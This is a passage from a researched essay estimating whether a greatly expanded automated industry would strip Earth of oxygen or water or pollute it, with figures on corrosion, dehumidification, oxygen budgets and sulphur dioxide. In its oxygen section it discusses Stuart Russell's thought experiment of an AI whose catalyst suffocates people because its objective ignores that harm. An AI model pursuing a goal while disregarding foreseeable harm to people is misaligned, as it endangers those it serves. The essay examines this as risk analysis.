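| San Juan, Argentina (arid, inland) | 10% | under 4 | under 3 | 4.6–4.9 µm | C2 |
| Stockholm, Sweden (temperate city) | 29–42% | 6–10 | under 3 | 18–28 µm | C2–C3 |
| Ponteau-Martigues, France (coast with high sulphur) | 35–50% | 36–121 | 125–158 | 66–84 µm | C4–C5 |
| Fort Sherman, Panama (tropical coast) | 82% | 42 | 325 | 373 µm | CX |

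Steel at Fort Sherman rusted about 80 times as fast as steel at San Juan. Highly corrosive sites like Fort Sherman aren't rare along warm coasts. *Atmospheric Corrosion Behavior of Q235 Steel Exposed to the Subtropical Marine Environment* also puts an offshore platform in the East China Sea in class CX, where 81 milligrams of chloride settle on each square metre per day.

Dryness matters, but clean air can matter more. In Prague, steel lost 55.6 µm in a year when 62 milligrams of sulphur dioxide landed on each square metre per day. In another year, with under 4 milligrams and slightly lower humidity, it lost 8.4 µm. For sites away from the sea, Chico and colleagues fit the formula

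C = −26.32 + 0.43T + 0.45H + 0.82S,

where C is the steel lost in micrometres, T the temperature in °C, H the relative humidity in per cent and S the sulphur dioxide deposit. For Prague's dirty year the formula gives 64 µm. Cutting the sulphur to 4 milligrams takes off 48 µm, while drying the air from 79% humidity to 50% takes off only 13.

ISO 9223 has its own formula, which *Prediction of RC Bridge Member Resistance Decreasing in Time under Various Conditions* reproduces. It multiplies the effects of sulphur and humidity instead of adding them. In the Prague example, less sulphur cuts the loss by about three-quarters and drier air by a little under half. The formulas disagree about how much drying helps, but both favour cleaning very dirty air. (Neither is much use in extremely dry air, where corrosion all but stops however much sulphur there is.)

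The ISO formula also gives a rough estimate of how much industry's own sulphur would corrode its machines. In some of its cleaner years, Stockholm has received about 1 milligram of sulphur dioxide per square metre per day. At that rate and in that climate, steel should lose about 6 µm in the first year. If sulphur dioxide deposition grew in proportion to industry, with no abatement, the first-year loss would be about 19 µm at 10 times today's industry, 100 µm at 250 times and 330 µm at 2,500 times.

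The last figure extrapolates well beyond the data. The figure for 250 times is more believable, because steel at Auby, an industrial town in northern France, lost 95 to 126 µm a year under deposits of 134 to 172 milligrams. Even at 330 µm a year, a bare steel plate a centimetre thick, rusting on one side, would take about 30 years to disappear. Outdoor steelwork could tolerate air that would be very harmful to forests and lungs.

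### What corrosion costs

The usual figure for the cost of corrosion is $2.5 trillion a year, or 3.4% of world output in 2013. It comes from *International Measures of Prevention, Application, and Economics of Corrosion Technologies Study* (2016), a report by Koch, Varney and colleagues for the corrosion engineers' association NACE International. They used five existing national studies, from India, the United States, Japan, Kuwait and the United Kingdom, and collected no new data. For each country, they calculated the cost of corrosion as a share of agriculture, industry and services, then applied those shares to nine regions of the world. They used India's percentages for China and Russia, and their European estimate relies on a British study from 1970.

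The regional results range from 1.0% of output in Japan to 5.0% in the Arab world, and differences in method probably explain much of that range. Estimates for the United States, each made with a different method, were 2.5% in 1949, 4.5% in 1975 and 3.1% in 1998.

No newer global figure is based on better measurements. *From Rust to Risk* (2025), published by NACE's successor, AMPP, still gives "more than $2.5 trillion". In *The carbon footprint of steel corrosion* (2022), Iannuzzi and Frankel estimate about $6 trillion for 2021, mostly by following a rule of thumb that indirect costs, such as lost production, equal the direct ones. They also assume that 15 to 33% of the world's steel output replaces corroded steel. They call this range arbitrary, and its main support is from the 1970s and early 1980s.

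On any of these figures, corrosion is a real but modest cost. It would matter even less to a fast-growing industry, because most of its machines would be new. If the stock of machines doubles every year, roughly as in Binder's central estimates, the average machine is about 1.4 years old. By that age, a centimetre-thick plate would have lost 0.4% of its thickness if it rusted on one side at 28 µm a year, the top of the Stockholm range in the table, and about 5% at Fort Sherman's rate. Rust mostly affects older machines, so there would be more reason to dry the air or make it inert once growth had slowed.

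### Machines kept in dry air or nitrogen

People already store machines in dry places. The US Air Force parks thousands of retired aircraft at Davis–Monthan, a base in the Arizona desert where the air is dry and the ground is hard enough to tow aircraft across. Crews also seal openings and spray a protective coating over many of the aircraft to keep out dust and heat. The Air Force has returned B-52 bombers to service after years of storage there.

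Electronics makers keep sensitive chips in cabinets filled with very dry air or nitrogen, partly because the chips' plastic cases absorb moisture. If a damp chip goes into a soldering oven, the water turns to steam and can crack the case.

The best-known test on working computers is Microsoft's Project Natick. In 2018 the company lowered a sealed steel tube of servers 36 metres to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. The tube was about the size of a shipping container and was filled with dry nitrogen. According to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, 855 servers ran underwater unattended for 25 months and eight days, while 135 ran in an ordinary data centre for comparison. Six of the submerged servers failed (0.7%), against eight on land (5.9%). Microsoft itself reports 864 servers underwater and a failure rate one-eighth of the rate on land.

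There were only 14 failures, so the factor of eight is imprecise. If servers fail independently, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 24. The effect is probably real, but it's hard to say how much of it was due to the nitrogen, because the tube also had steady temperatures and no visitors. Microsoft's team suspected that the main causes were the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into components, and DCD reports that the company also pointed to the steady temperature outside. Testing the nitrogen alone would have required a second group of servers in an ordinary building filled with air, with the same temperatures and no people.

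Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's data-centre operations, told DCD that Project Natick had worked but that she wasn't building undersea data centres anywhere in the world. The company still calls Natick a research platform for ideas such as cooling servers in liquid. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* cites outside experts who said it had never been a feasible option for businesses, but the Chinese firm Highlander has since put a 1,433-ton commercial undersea data centre off Hainan.

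Cutting the failure rate by a factor of eight would also reduce server replacements only slightly. The land servers failed at about 2.8% a year, but Microsoft expected to replace every server in an unstaffed data centre about every five years anyway, or 20% a year. Preventing most failures would therefore cut total replacements from roughly 23% of servers a year to a little over 20%.

### Corrosive gases and electronics

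Unprotected circuit boards are much more sensitive to some gases than people are. ISA-71.04, a standard from the International Society of Automation, classifies air by how fast it tarnishes strips of copper and silver. In its mildest class, G1, the corrosion layer grows by less than 30 nanometres a month on copper and 20 on silver. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers whose guidelines many data centres follow, recommends staying within those limits. It also lowers its recommended maximum humidity from 70% to 50% where the air is more corrosive.

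For the same mild class, ISA-71.04 gives approximate gas levels of under 10 parts per billion for sulphur dioxide, 3 for hydrogen sulphide and 1 for chlorine, with humidity below 50%. The World Health Organization's daily guideline for sulphur dioxide is about 15 parts per billion, and workplace limits for hydrogen sulphide are usually thousands of parts per billion. A technician could therefore work for years in air that slowly turns the silver on circuit boards to sulphide and shorts the contacts.

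An industry with computers to protect has a selfish reason to limit acid gases, which would also help organisms. But the operator of a data centre can instead put chemical filters on its air intake and leave the smelter next door as it is. The smelter's owner would have to clean the chimney only if that cost less than filtering the air for every sensitive machine downwind. Operators could also move the machines.

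### Machines that need air or moisture

Very dry air lets static charge build up, because surfaces hold less water to carry it away. A person walking across a carpet can build up around 35,000 volts in very dry air but only about 1,500 in humid air, and some chips can be damaged by 100 volts or less. Conveyor belts and flowing powders also build up charge, so machine industry would have this problem even without people. Earthing and conductive floors remove most of the charge, and ASHRAE's recommended range already extends down to roughly 10% humidity at normal data-centre temperatures.

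Graphite blocks called brushes carry current to the spinning part of many older motors and generators. Graphite is slippery only when water vapour or a similar gas covers the edges of its crystals. Around the time of the Second World War, aircraft began flying high enough to reach very dry air, and their generator brushes sometimes wore to dust within hours. Engineers solved this by adding other materials to the graphite, and many newer motors have no brushes. Molybdenum disulphide, another solid lubricant, works better in dry air or a vacuum than in damp air, so designers can choose a lubricant to suit dry or damp conditions.

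Oxygen also protects some metals. Aluminium, titanium and stainless steel resist corrosion because they have an oxide film a few nanometres thick, which grows back quickly when scratched. In a vacuum the film can't grow back, and clean metal surfaces that rub together may weld together. Engineers think something like this helped jam the main antenna of the Galileo spacecraft in 1991. Removing oxygen doesn't reliably protect buried steel either, because some bacteria in wet, airless soil speed up its corrosion.

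Cooling is a weaker reason to keep the present air. Fans need a gas to blow, but nitrogen carries heat about as well as air does, and Natick released its heat into the sea. Liquid water is harder to replace, because cooling towers evaporate it and chip factories rinse wafers in it. On a planet without rain, machine industry would need less paint but would be short of water. Industry also needs oxygen for most furnaces that burn fuel.

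Finished electric machines do best in clean air of low to moderate humidity, and most of them would work without oxygen. So Landry's premise is partly right, but the range that suits computers overlaps with ordinary indoor air and with the outdoor air of many dry places where people live.

### What drying the planet would take

About 500,000 cubic kilometres of water evaporate from the Earth each year, mostly from the sea. Each kilogram carries about 2.45 megajoules of latent heat, the energy that turned it from liquid to vapour. The total flow is

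(5 × 10¹⁷ kg × 2.45 × 10⁶ J/kg) ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ s) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁶ W,

or roughly 40,000 terawatts (TW). People use about 20 TW, so this is some 2,000 times present human energy use. The air holds only about 13,000 cubic kilometres of water at any moment. If all of it vanished tonight, evaporation at the usual rate would replace it in nine or ten days. Drying the air would therefore be a job that never ended.

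The 40,000 TW is heat supplied by sunlight. Dehumidifiers would need less electricity than that because they move the heat rather than generate it. A decent electric dehumidifier uses about half a kilowatt-hour per kilogram of water, or about 28,500 TW for the whole planet. One at the physical limit of efficiency, removing water from air at 50% humidity, would need about 1,500 TW. The table compares both figures with the energy that an industry would have if its energy use grew in proportion to its size.

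| Size of industry | Total energy use | Needed by perfect dehumidifiers | Needed by ordinary dehumidifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 TW | 73 times the total | 1,400 times the total |
| 10 times | 200 TW | 7 times the total | 140 times the total |
| 250 times | 5,000 TW | 29% of the total | 6 times the total |
| 2,500 times | 50,000 TW | 3% of the total | 57% of the total |

These estimates are probably low. If the humidity of the air over the sea fell from 80% to 50%, the shortfall of vapour that drives evaporation would be 2.5 times as large, although the water would also cool and slow the process. The machines would have to store the collected water where it couldn't evaporate again, and at the largest size their waste heat would evaporate more of it. By the table's figures, drying the planet is impossible at 10 times today's industry and would take an absurd amount of resources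 at 250 times, but it might still be feasible at 2,500 times with near-perfect equipment.

Freezing the planet would also dry the air, using fewer resources than dehumidifiers. Chico and colleagues excluded stations with average temperatures below 0 °C from their analysis because ice keeps oxygen off the metal and makes corrosion extremely slow. Giant shades in space could freeze the oceans and reduce evaporation, but almost everything alive would die. An industry able to build such shades would more likely build them to collect sunlight, with less rust as a small added benefit.

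### Sealing the machine instead

Drying only the air around the machines would take far less energy than any of this. A factory hall ten metres high might hold 10,000 cubic metres of air and lose a tenth of it to leaks every hour. If each cubic metre of replacement air brings in 5 grams of unwanted water, the hall takes in 5 kilograms an hour, which an ordinary dehumidifier can remove with 2.5 kilowatts. Even if halls like this covered the entire surface of the Earth, drying all of them would take about 1,300 TW, less than a twentieth of what the same dehumidifiers would need to dry the open air.

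The comparison is more lopsided for oxygen. A 40-foot shipping container holds less than 20 kilograms of it, so filling Natick's tube with nitrogen displaced roughly that much to protect more than 850 servers. The atmosphere contains about a million billion tonnes of oxygen. A hundred million servers packed in the same way would need about 116,000 tubes, and filling those with nitrogen would displace some 2,200 tonnes of oxygen. Doing the same for 2,500 times as many servers would displace only about one part in 200 million of the atmosphere's supply.

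Many machines don't need a sealed room either. A zinc coating 85 µm thick protects steel for 40 years or more in ordinary inland air. The operators of Japan's Akashi Kaikyō suspension bridge, which stands over salt water, blow dry air through its main cables. Koch and colleagues report that carmakers moved to better paints and more resistant materials after 1975. By 1999 the yearly cost of corrosion to American car makers and owners, excluding depreciation, had fallen by about half after adjusting for inflation, even though the average car on the road was 49% older. They caution that the studies being compared used different methods. They also estimate that industry could avoid 15 to 35% of its corrosion costs with methods already available.

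Competition between machines would favour sealing too. If one firm paid to dry the atmosphere, its rivals' machines would also last longer, and the rivals would pay nothing. A firm that painted its own robots would keep the whole benefit. A single system running all of industry wouldn't have this problem, but sealing its machines would still cost less than drying the atmosphere.

*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues that life could survive only behind a barrier separating it from the machines' environment, and that an AI would have no reason to maintain one. For rust, the barrier can go around the machine, and the machine's operator has good reason to maintain it. This answers only the argument that machines would remove air and water to avoid corrosion, since painting a robot does not stop the robot's factory from poisoning a river.

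A weaker version of the argument still holds. An industry with no reason to remove oxygen or water on purpose might still use them up while doing something else, and its operators would see little sign of this in their electric machines. They would notice sulphur and salt, which damage equipment. But falling oxygen would not harm most motors and computers, and steel would rust a little more slowly.

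## Whether industry could use up the oxygen in the air

In a thought experiment in *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking an AI to reverse the acidification of the oceans. According to the book-summary site Aibrary, the AI devises a catalyst that works perfectly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and many people suffocate.

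Russell's wider argument doesn't depend on the chemistry. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article based on the book, he argues that people can't specify an objective completely. A machine pursuing a fixed objective may predict that its plan will harm people and still give that harm no weight, because the objective leaves it out. But losing a quarter of the oxygen in the air would not suffocate most people, and a quarter is far more than industry could easily remove.

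### What losing a quarter of the oxygen would do

The body responds to oxygen's partial pressure, which is the part of total air pressure due to oxygen. Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, put it at 159 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for dry air at sea level. If the air lost a quarter of its oxygen, this would fall to 119 mmHg, about what people breathe today at an altitude of 2,400 metres. Mexico City and Addis Ababa are near that height, and Bogotá is higher. Airlines generally keep cabin pressure at or above the level found at 8,000 feet (2,440 metres), so passengers can spend hours at close to the same oxygen pressure.

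People can manage this because haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, is almost full of oxygen at sea level and stays nearly full when the oxygen pressure drops a little. Mitochondria, the parts of cells that use the oxygen, work at full speed until the oxygen pressure around them falls to 1 or 2 mmHg. Hard exercise uses up most of the margin between the oxygen pressure in the blood and the pressure mitochondria need. At Russell's level, a healthy person's maximum oxygen use during exercise would fall by roughly a tenth.

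Some people would still die. Keeling and colleagues cite a study of emphysema patients in which those living at 2,133 metres died at an average age of 68.1, compared with 70.1 at 1,372 metres. Highland cities, which already have less oxygen, would also lose a quarter of it. Bogotá's air would be like today's air at about 4,900 metres, close to the altitude of the highest permanent towns. El Alto in Bolivia, at about 4,150 metres, would have air like today's at 6,300 metres, and its people would have to leave. Most of the world's population lives much lower and would survive.

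Losing half the oxygen would leave people at sea level with about as much as they would now get at 5,500 metres, which is higher than any permanent town. Healthy people can stand even less oxygen for a short time. In *Validity of pulse oximetry measures for heart rate and oxygen saturation*, 17 volunteers breathed air with as little as 9% oxygen, equivalent to a 57% loss. Their blood oxygen saturation fell from 98% to 64% on average, with large differences between people. A loss of about 70% would kill within minutes. Russell's example would therefore work much better if the catalyst used up two-thirds of the oxygen.

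### How much oxygen there is

The air holds about 1.2 million gigatonnes of oxygen (a gigatonne is a billion tonnes), or some 145,000 tonnes per person. *Scripps O2 Global Oxygen Measurements*, from the Scripps O2 Program, a California group that has tracked oxygen since 1989, puts the current decline at 19 out of every million oxygen molecules a year, or about 23 gigatonnes. *Stealing the breath of life*, an opinion piece on the site Pearls and Irritations, gives about four parts per million a year, which is the same rate expressed as a share of all the molecules in air, about a fifth of which are oxygen. Keeling and colleagues estimate from a model that oxygen's pressure in the air fell by 0.21 mmHg, or about 0.13%, between pre-industrial times and 2018.

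Burning fossil fuels is the main reason oxygen in the air is declining. It uses more oxygen than the air loses, according to the Scripps group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Fuel burned in 2005 should have removed about 25 oxygen molecules per million, but plants worldwide have been gaining mass and releasing oxygen, which offsets part of the loss.

Researchers disagree about whether the decline will speed up. *The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation* (Martin, McKenna and Livina, 2016) discusses a model that predicts an increasingly rapid fall with "potentially devastating consequences for human health". Keeling and colleagues reject this prediction because it comes from fitting a parabola to recent measurements and extending it, which in effect assumes that fuel use can keep growing without ever exhausting the fuel. Their own simulation, based on a simple model of carbon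 and climate, matches the 1991–2018 record without being tuned to the oxygen data. Their argument seems decisive for an economy that runs on fossil fuels, and the same objection applies to an automated one, because an industry that doubles every year would exhaust its fuel sooner.

The geochemist Wallace Broecker argued in "Man's Oxygen Reserves" (*Science*, 1970) that there is too little fossil fuel to use up the oxygen in the air. According to the Scripps O2 Program's summary of his argument, burning all the reserves, which are mostly coal, would remove only a few per cent of the oxygen.

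### Burning the fuel, the forests and the rock

Keeling and colleagues take 5,000 gigatonnes of carbon as an estimate of all the fossil fuel that people might ever extract. Fossil fuels also contain hydrogen, which burns to water, so burning them uses about 1.4 oxygen molecules per carbon atom on average. Burning all of it would therefore remove 1.6% of the oxygen in the air, lowering oxygen's partial pressure at sea level by 2.5 mmHg. For someone living there, this would be like moving about 130 metres uphill. The carbon dioxide would meanwhile cause catastrophic warming. Above about 3,000 metres, people might have slightly more oxygen than now, because a warmer atmosphere expands upwards and raises the pressure on mountains.

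The size of the industry changes how quickly this happens. The table assumes that fuel use grows in proportion to industry, starting from about 10 gigatonnes of carbon a year today.

| Size of industry | Share of the air's oxygen burned each year | Time to burn 5,000 gigatonnes of carbon | Time to lose a quarter of the oxygen if fuel never ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.003% | 500 years | 8,000 years |
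| 10 times | 0.03% | 50 years | 800 years |
| 250 times | 0.8% | 2 years | 32 years |
| 2,500 times | 8% | 10 weeks | 3 years |

Industry of any size in the table would run out of fossil fuel while the air still had more than 98% of its oxygen, so burning that fuel could not lead to the outcome in the last column.

Destroying the living world would remove even less oxygen. Keeling and colleagues calculate that the air would lose 1.2% of its oxygen if photosynthesis stopped and everything in vegetation, soil and permafrost rotted. Most of that loss would come from dead matter in the ground. Living things contain only around 550 gigatonnes of carbon, and burning all of them would use about 0.14% of the oxygen in the air. Decay uses up virtually all the oxygen that plants produce. The large stock in the air built up over hundreds of millions of years because sediments buried a little carbon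 before it could rot. If expanding industry killed every plant, people would starve while the air still had plenty of oxygen.

Removing Russell's quarter of the oxygen by burning pure carbon would take about 110,000 gigatonnes, 22 times the 5,000-gigatonne estimate. Natural gas uses more oxygen per carbon atom, but even an all-gas supply would have to contain some 57,000 gigatonnes of carbon. *O2h no is our oxygen running out* (2010) gives 25,000 gigatonnes as its highest estimate of recoverable carbon. Burning that much carbon in ordinary fuel would remove about 8% of the oxygen, leaving air at sea level with about as much oxygen as air now has at 700 metres, roughly Madrid's altitude.

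Rocks contain enough carbon to use up all the oxygen, but according to the same article, most of it is so dilute that extracting it would take more energy than burning it would yield. That makes it a poor fuel, but a machine industry that ran on sunlight or nuclear power could still burn it as an impurity when roasting crushed rock for metals. Using up a quarter of the oxygen this way would mean roasting 11 million gigatonnes of shale containing 1% carbon, enough to cover all the land on Earth to a depth of nearly 30 metres. People now extract about 100 gigatonnes of all materials a year, so an industry 2,500 times as large would need 44 years to dig up that much shale, even if it dug up nothing else. The roasting would also raise carbon dioxide to around 5% of the air, before the oceans absorbed any, which would probably harm people more than the loss of oxygen.

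Russell's catalyst wouldn't have to burn carbon, but it would have to combine the oxygen with something, and nitrogen is the only other candidate that is plentiful in air and seawater. Nitrogen, oxygen and water can in principle form dilute nitric acid and release a little energy, although no known catalyst could do this on anything like the scale required. Using a quarter of the oxygen this way would produce more than enough acid to overwhelm the sea's natural alkalinity, so an AI asked to make the oceans less acidic would have made them more acidic.

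### Why smelting doesn't drain the air

Most of the metal that industry uses comes from oxides, in which it is already bound to oxygen. Iron ore is largely Fe₂O₃. Smelting removes the oxygen, and iron that rusts completely takes up the same amount again, 0.43 tonnes per tonne of iron. The world has roughly 30 gigatonnes of steel in use. If an industry 2,500 times as large had 2,500 times as much steel and all of it rusted, the rust would contain oxygen equal to 2.7% of what is in the air now.

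Whether the air loses anything over the whole cycle depends on how the smelter removes the oxygen. A blast furnace uses carbon from coke, so the oxygen leaves the ore as carbon dioxide, and later rusting takes fresh oxygen from the air. Over the full cycle the air loses as much oxygen as it would if someone had simply burned the coke, and the limit on fuel already covers that. Electrolysis, which uses an electric current to split the ore, can release the oxygen as gas:

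2Fe₂O₃ → 4Fe + 3O₂

Rusting then brings the balance back to zero. An industry that kept building would have a growing stock of unrusted metal and would slightly raise the oxygen level. Today's aluminium smelters run on electricity but don't add oxygen to the air, because their carbon electrodes burn away and turn the ore's oxygen into carbon dioxide. Engineers have been developing electrodes that don't burn.

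Copper, zinc, lead and some nickel come mainly from sulphide ores, which contain sulphur in place of oxygen. Smelters burn off the sulphur with oxygen from the air. Producing a tonne of copper from its most common ore, CuFeS₂, uses about 1.9 tonnes of oxygen, including the oxygen that eventually turns the sulphur into sulphate and rusts the leftover iron. At today's output of around 23 million tonnes a year, copper production uses about a thousandth as much oxygen as burning fuel does. At 2,500 times that output, it would use less than 0.01% of the oxygen in the air each year, and known copper deposits would run out within weeks. The sulphur dioxide from these smelters is far more dangerous than their use of oxygen.

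### Tanks, coasts and the open sea

Oxygen can run out in small spaces. In a sealed, damp steel tank holding 50 cubic metres of air, rusting about 30 micrometres of steel from the inner walls would lower the oxygen to 10%, the level at which people faint. Bare steel outdoors in Stockholm loses roughly that much in a year. Sailors and welders have died after climbing into such tanks and cargo holds, because people get little warning that oxygen is low. A machine industry would have many of these places, along with server halls deliberately filled with nitrogen, but they would be deadly only to people who went inside.

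Oxygen loss is a more important concern in water than in air. A litre of surface seawater holds about 8 milligrams of oxygen, while a litre of air holds about 280. All the oxygen dissolved in the ocean is about 0.6% of the amount in the air, so a loss too small to matter to people can suffocate fish.

The oceans lost 2% of their oxygen between 1960 and 2010, according to Nautilus' *The Ocean Is Having Trouble Breathing*. That is about 20 times the share of its oxygen that the air loses in 50 years at its current rate. National Geographic reports that low-oxygen zones have grown by nearly 1.7 million square miles (4.4 million square kilometres) since the 1960s. In some places off southern California, water about 200 metres down lost nearly a third of its oxygen in 25 years.

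The oceans are losing oxygen for two main reasons, as UBC Science's *Ancient marine deoxygenation events highlight the fragility of our oceans' biochemical cycles* explains. The first is warming, which slows the currents that carry oxygen downwards and weakens the exchange between sea and air. Warmer water also holds less gas, a little under 2% less for each degree. The second is nitrogen and phosphorus running off farmland. These nutrients feed algae, and when the algae die and sink, bacteria use up oxygen as they consume them. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Our Oceans Are Starting to Suffocate* adds sewage as another source of these nutrients.

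Machine industry would affect the two causes differently. Because machines don't eat, an expansion that replaced farms with factories would need less fertiliser and might let some coastal waters recover. Warming would get worse for as long as the industry burned fuel. At 10 times today's size, it could burn the full 5,000 gigatonnes of carbon in about 50 years and warm the planet by five degrees or more, though the deep ocean would take centuries to respond fully. Wide stretches of sea could then lose most of their fish. That would be a serious loss of food for people, but the air would still have enough oxygen for them to breathe normally.

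### Furnaces that need oxygen too

In *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, Balbi and Frank (2023) argue that large-scale industry needs oxygen in the air. If they are right, an industry would have its own reason not to use it up. Both are astrophysicists interested in which planets could develop technology that astronomers might detect. In laboratory tests with paper, fires wouldn't burn below about 16% oxygen, were hard to start below 18.5% and started reliably only above 20%. Balbi and Frank settle on about 18% as the minimum for open-air combustion. Animals can live on less, so a planet might have intelligent life that could never smelt copper. They call this the oxygen bottleneck and say it would apply even to artificial life, which wouldn't breathe oxygen but would need enough of it in the air for heavy industry.

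If that were right, industry would have to stop, or protect the oxygen, well before people suffocated. Furnaces would go out once the air had lost about a seventh of its oxygen, while people at sea level can survive the loss of a quarter.

Balbi and Frank's argument is convincing for a civilisation that is just starting out, which is the case they develop. A species without electricity needs fire to make its first metal tools. They accept that concentrated sunlight or geothermal heat could work in principle, but consider burning wood much easier to begin with. Machine industry, however, would inherit power stations and electric furnaces from people. Most of the modern processes on their list, such as making fertiliser at 450 °C and refining oil at 370 °C, need heat but not a flame. Rockets do carry liquid oxygen, but electrolysis can produce oxygen from water. Even a furnace that burns fuel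 can work with less oxygen in the air than a sheet of paper needs to burn, because operators can preheat the air or add oxygen, as many steelworks already do. Balbi and Frank assert the claim about artificial life in a single sentence and don't consider an industry that runs on electricity.

An indifferent industry might still burn fuel for a while, because Binder estimates that a fossil-fuelled economy would double somewhat faster than a solar or nuclear one. But burning all 5,000 gigatonnes of carbon would not reach the bottleneck. It would lower oxygen from 20.9% of the air to about 20.6%, and paper still catches fire at that level. Critch expects automated firms to deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Of the three, oxygen is therefore the least likely to be depleted.

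## Pollutants released into air and water

Oxygen makes up a fifth of the air, so even a very large industry would take a long time to change that share much. Most pollutants start at concentrations near zero, which industry can multiply many times over, and some do harm at a few parts per billion.

### Which pollutants also damage machines

The lifetimes in the table are rounded, and those for soil and sea vary a great deal from place to place.

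| Pollutant | Effect on machines | Effect on organisms | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid gases | Rust, tarnished contacts | Lung disease, damaged leaves, acid lakes | Days in air |
| Salts | Rust, short circuits | Crop failure, death of freshwater fish | Days in air, years or longer in soil |
| Fine dust | Blocked filters, dim solar panels, ruined chips | Heart and lung disease | Days to weeks in air |
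| Carbon dioxide | Faster rusting of steel inside concrete | Warming, more acidic seas | Centuries to hundreds of thousands of years |
| Ozone-depleting gases | Brittle plastics | Skin cancer, eye damage, weaker crops | Often 50 to 100 years |
| Fluorinated gases from chip making | Almost none | Warming | About 570 to 50,000 years |
| Mercury | Almost none | Nerve damage | Months in air, centuries in soil and sea |
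| Dioxins | None | Disrupted development, cancer | Decades in soil |
| PFAS ("forever chemicals") | None | Weaker immunity, some cancers | Many have no known natural end |

The pollutants that damage machines also disappear fastest, because a gas that reacts readily with metal usually reacts with water, leaves and soil too. Rain removes it within days. Compounds that don't react with metal tend not to react with most other things either, so they build up.

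An operator indifferent to life therefore has its own reason to limit acid gases, salts and dust, but hardly any reason to limit other pollutants. Even its reason to limit acid gases is fairly weak, because it can paint its steel and filter the air entering its computers.

### Sulphur dioxide at three scales

Sulphur in coal, oil and metal ores burns to sulphur dioxide. Within days, most of it settles or turns into sulphuric acid:

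2SO₂ + O₂ + 2H₂O → 2H₂SO₄

Some of the acid falls as rain and harms roots and fish. The rest hangs in the air as a haze of fine particles.

Industry now emits roughly 75 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. The table scales this up with industrial output, keeping emissions per unit of output at today's level. The rain figures assume that all the sulphur becomes acid, spreads evenly over the Earth and is not neutralised. The haze figures assume that the acid stays in the lowest two kilometres of air for five days. Laki, a volcanic fissure in Iceland, released about 120 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide over eight months in 1783 and 1784.

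| Size of industry | Sulphur dioxide a year | Laki eruptions a year | Average rain | Haze (micrograms per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 75 million tonnes | 0.6 | pH 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 750 million tonnes | 6 | pH 4.3 | 15 |
| 250 times | 19 billion tonnes | 160 | pH 3 | 400 |
| 2,500 times | 190 billion tonnes | 1,600 | pH 2 | 4,000 |

If industry were 10 times its present size, rain everywhere would be about as acidic as it was in the eastern United States around 1980, when many mountain lakes lost their fish. Farmers could still grow most crops by spreading lime. Rain at pH 3 damages the leaves of many crops directly. A haze of 400 micrograms per cubic meter is 80 times the World Health Organization's yearly guideline for fine particles. At 2,500 times today's industry, the rain would be as acidic as lemon juice, and the haze would be about as thick as the London smog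 of December 1952, which killed at least 4,000 people within weeks.

A famine after Laki's eruption killed about a fifth of Iceland's people, but sulphur doesn't explain all the deaths, because fluorine from the lava also poisoned their livestock. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released only 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991, but it still cooled the world by about half a degree because the gas reached the stratosphere, where the haze it forms lasts for a year or more. Chimneys release the gas near the ground, so each tonne cools the planet less and does more harm to lungs and leaves.

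The worst cases in the table couldn't last long, because most of the sulphur comes from fossil fuel, which an industry 2,500 times today's size would use up in ten weeks. Ten weeks of strong acid could still destroy a growing season. Burning all the fuel would release around 38 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide, about 300 times as much as the Laki eruption. The Deccan Traps, a vast series of eruptions in India around the time the dinosaurs died out, probably released more than a hundred times that amount, but over hundreds of thousands of years.

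Emissions per unit of output would fall sharply if the industry ran on sunlight or nuclear power, or if its smelters captured their sulphur to make acid for processing ore. They would rise if the industry stopped using the pollution controls that today's figure already reflects, or if smelting made up a larger share of the economy, as in Binder's fastest-growing case.

### Carbon dioxide and the sea

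People emit about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, and the sea takes up roughly a quarter of what they emit. Dissolved carbon dioxide is a weak acid that uses up carbonate:

CO₂ + H₂O + CO₃²⁻ → 2HCO₃⁻

Corals, oysters and many plankton build their skeletons and shells from calcium and carbonate. When carbonate runs short, they grow more slowly, and if the water becomes acidic enough, their shells dissolve. The pH of surface seawater has fallen from about 8.2 before industrialization to a little under 8.1, an increase in acidity of around 30%.

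Burning 5,000 gigatonnes of carbon over 50 years, as an industry 10 times today's size could, would lower the pH of the ocean's surface water to roughly 7.4. An industry 250 times today's size would burn it in two years, leaving surface water too little time to mix with the deep ocean, and the pH might fall to 7.3. At either level, the mineral in coral skeletons would dissolve in most surface water. The air would hold up to about 0.28% carbon dioxide, as in a badly ventilated classroom, while prolonged exposure becomes dangerous to people at around 3%. At least a quarter of the emitted carbon dioxide would still be in the air after a thousand years.

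Cement could take carbon dioxide beyond the limit set by the fuel supply. Kilns make it by heating limestone, which gives off carbon dioxide whatever heats the kiln:

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂

Heating limestone to make cement now releases about 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At 10 times that rate, it would raise carbon dioxide in the air by 2 parts per million a year, not far below the present rise from all sources. At 2,500 times, it would add about 500 parts per million a year and reach the 3% danger level in around 60 years, ignoring what the sea and the concrete would reabsorb. Limestone would not run out before then. However, machines might build mostly in metal and not need so much concrete.

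### Gases that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Nothing in the lower air breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the ground from ultraviolet light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

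ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom is unchanged after it destroys an ozone molecule, so it can destroy tens of thousands more before another reaction binds it. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the surface and damages DNA in skin, leaves and plankton. People can limit their exposure by staying indoors, which isn't possible for field crops such as wheat.

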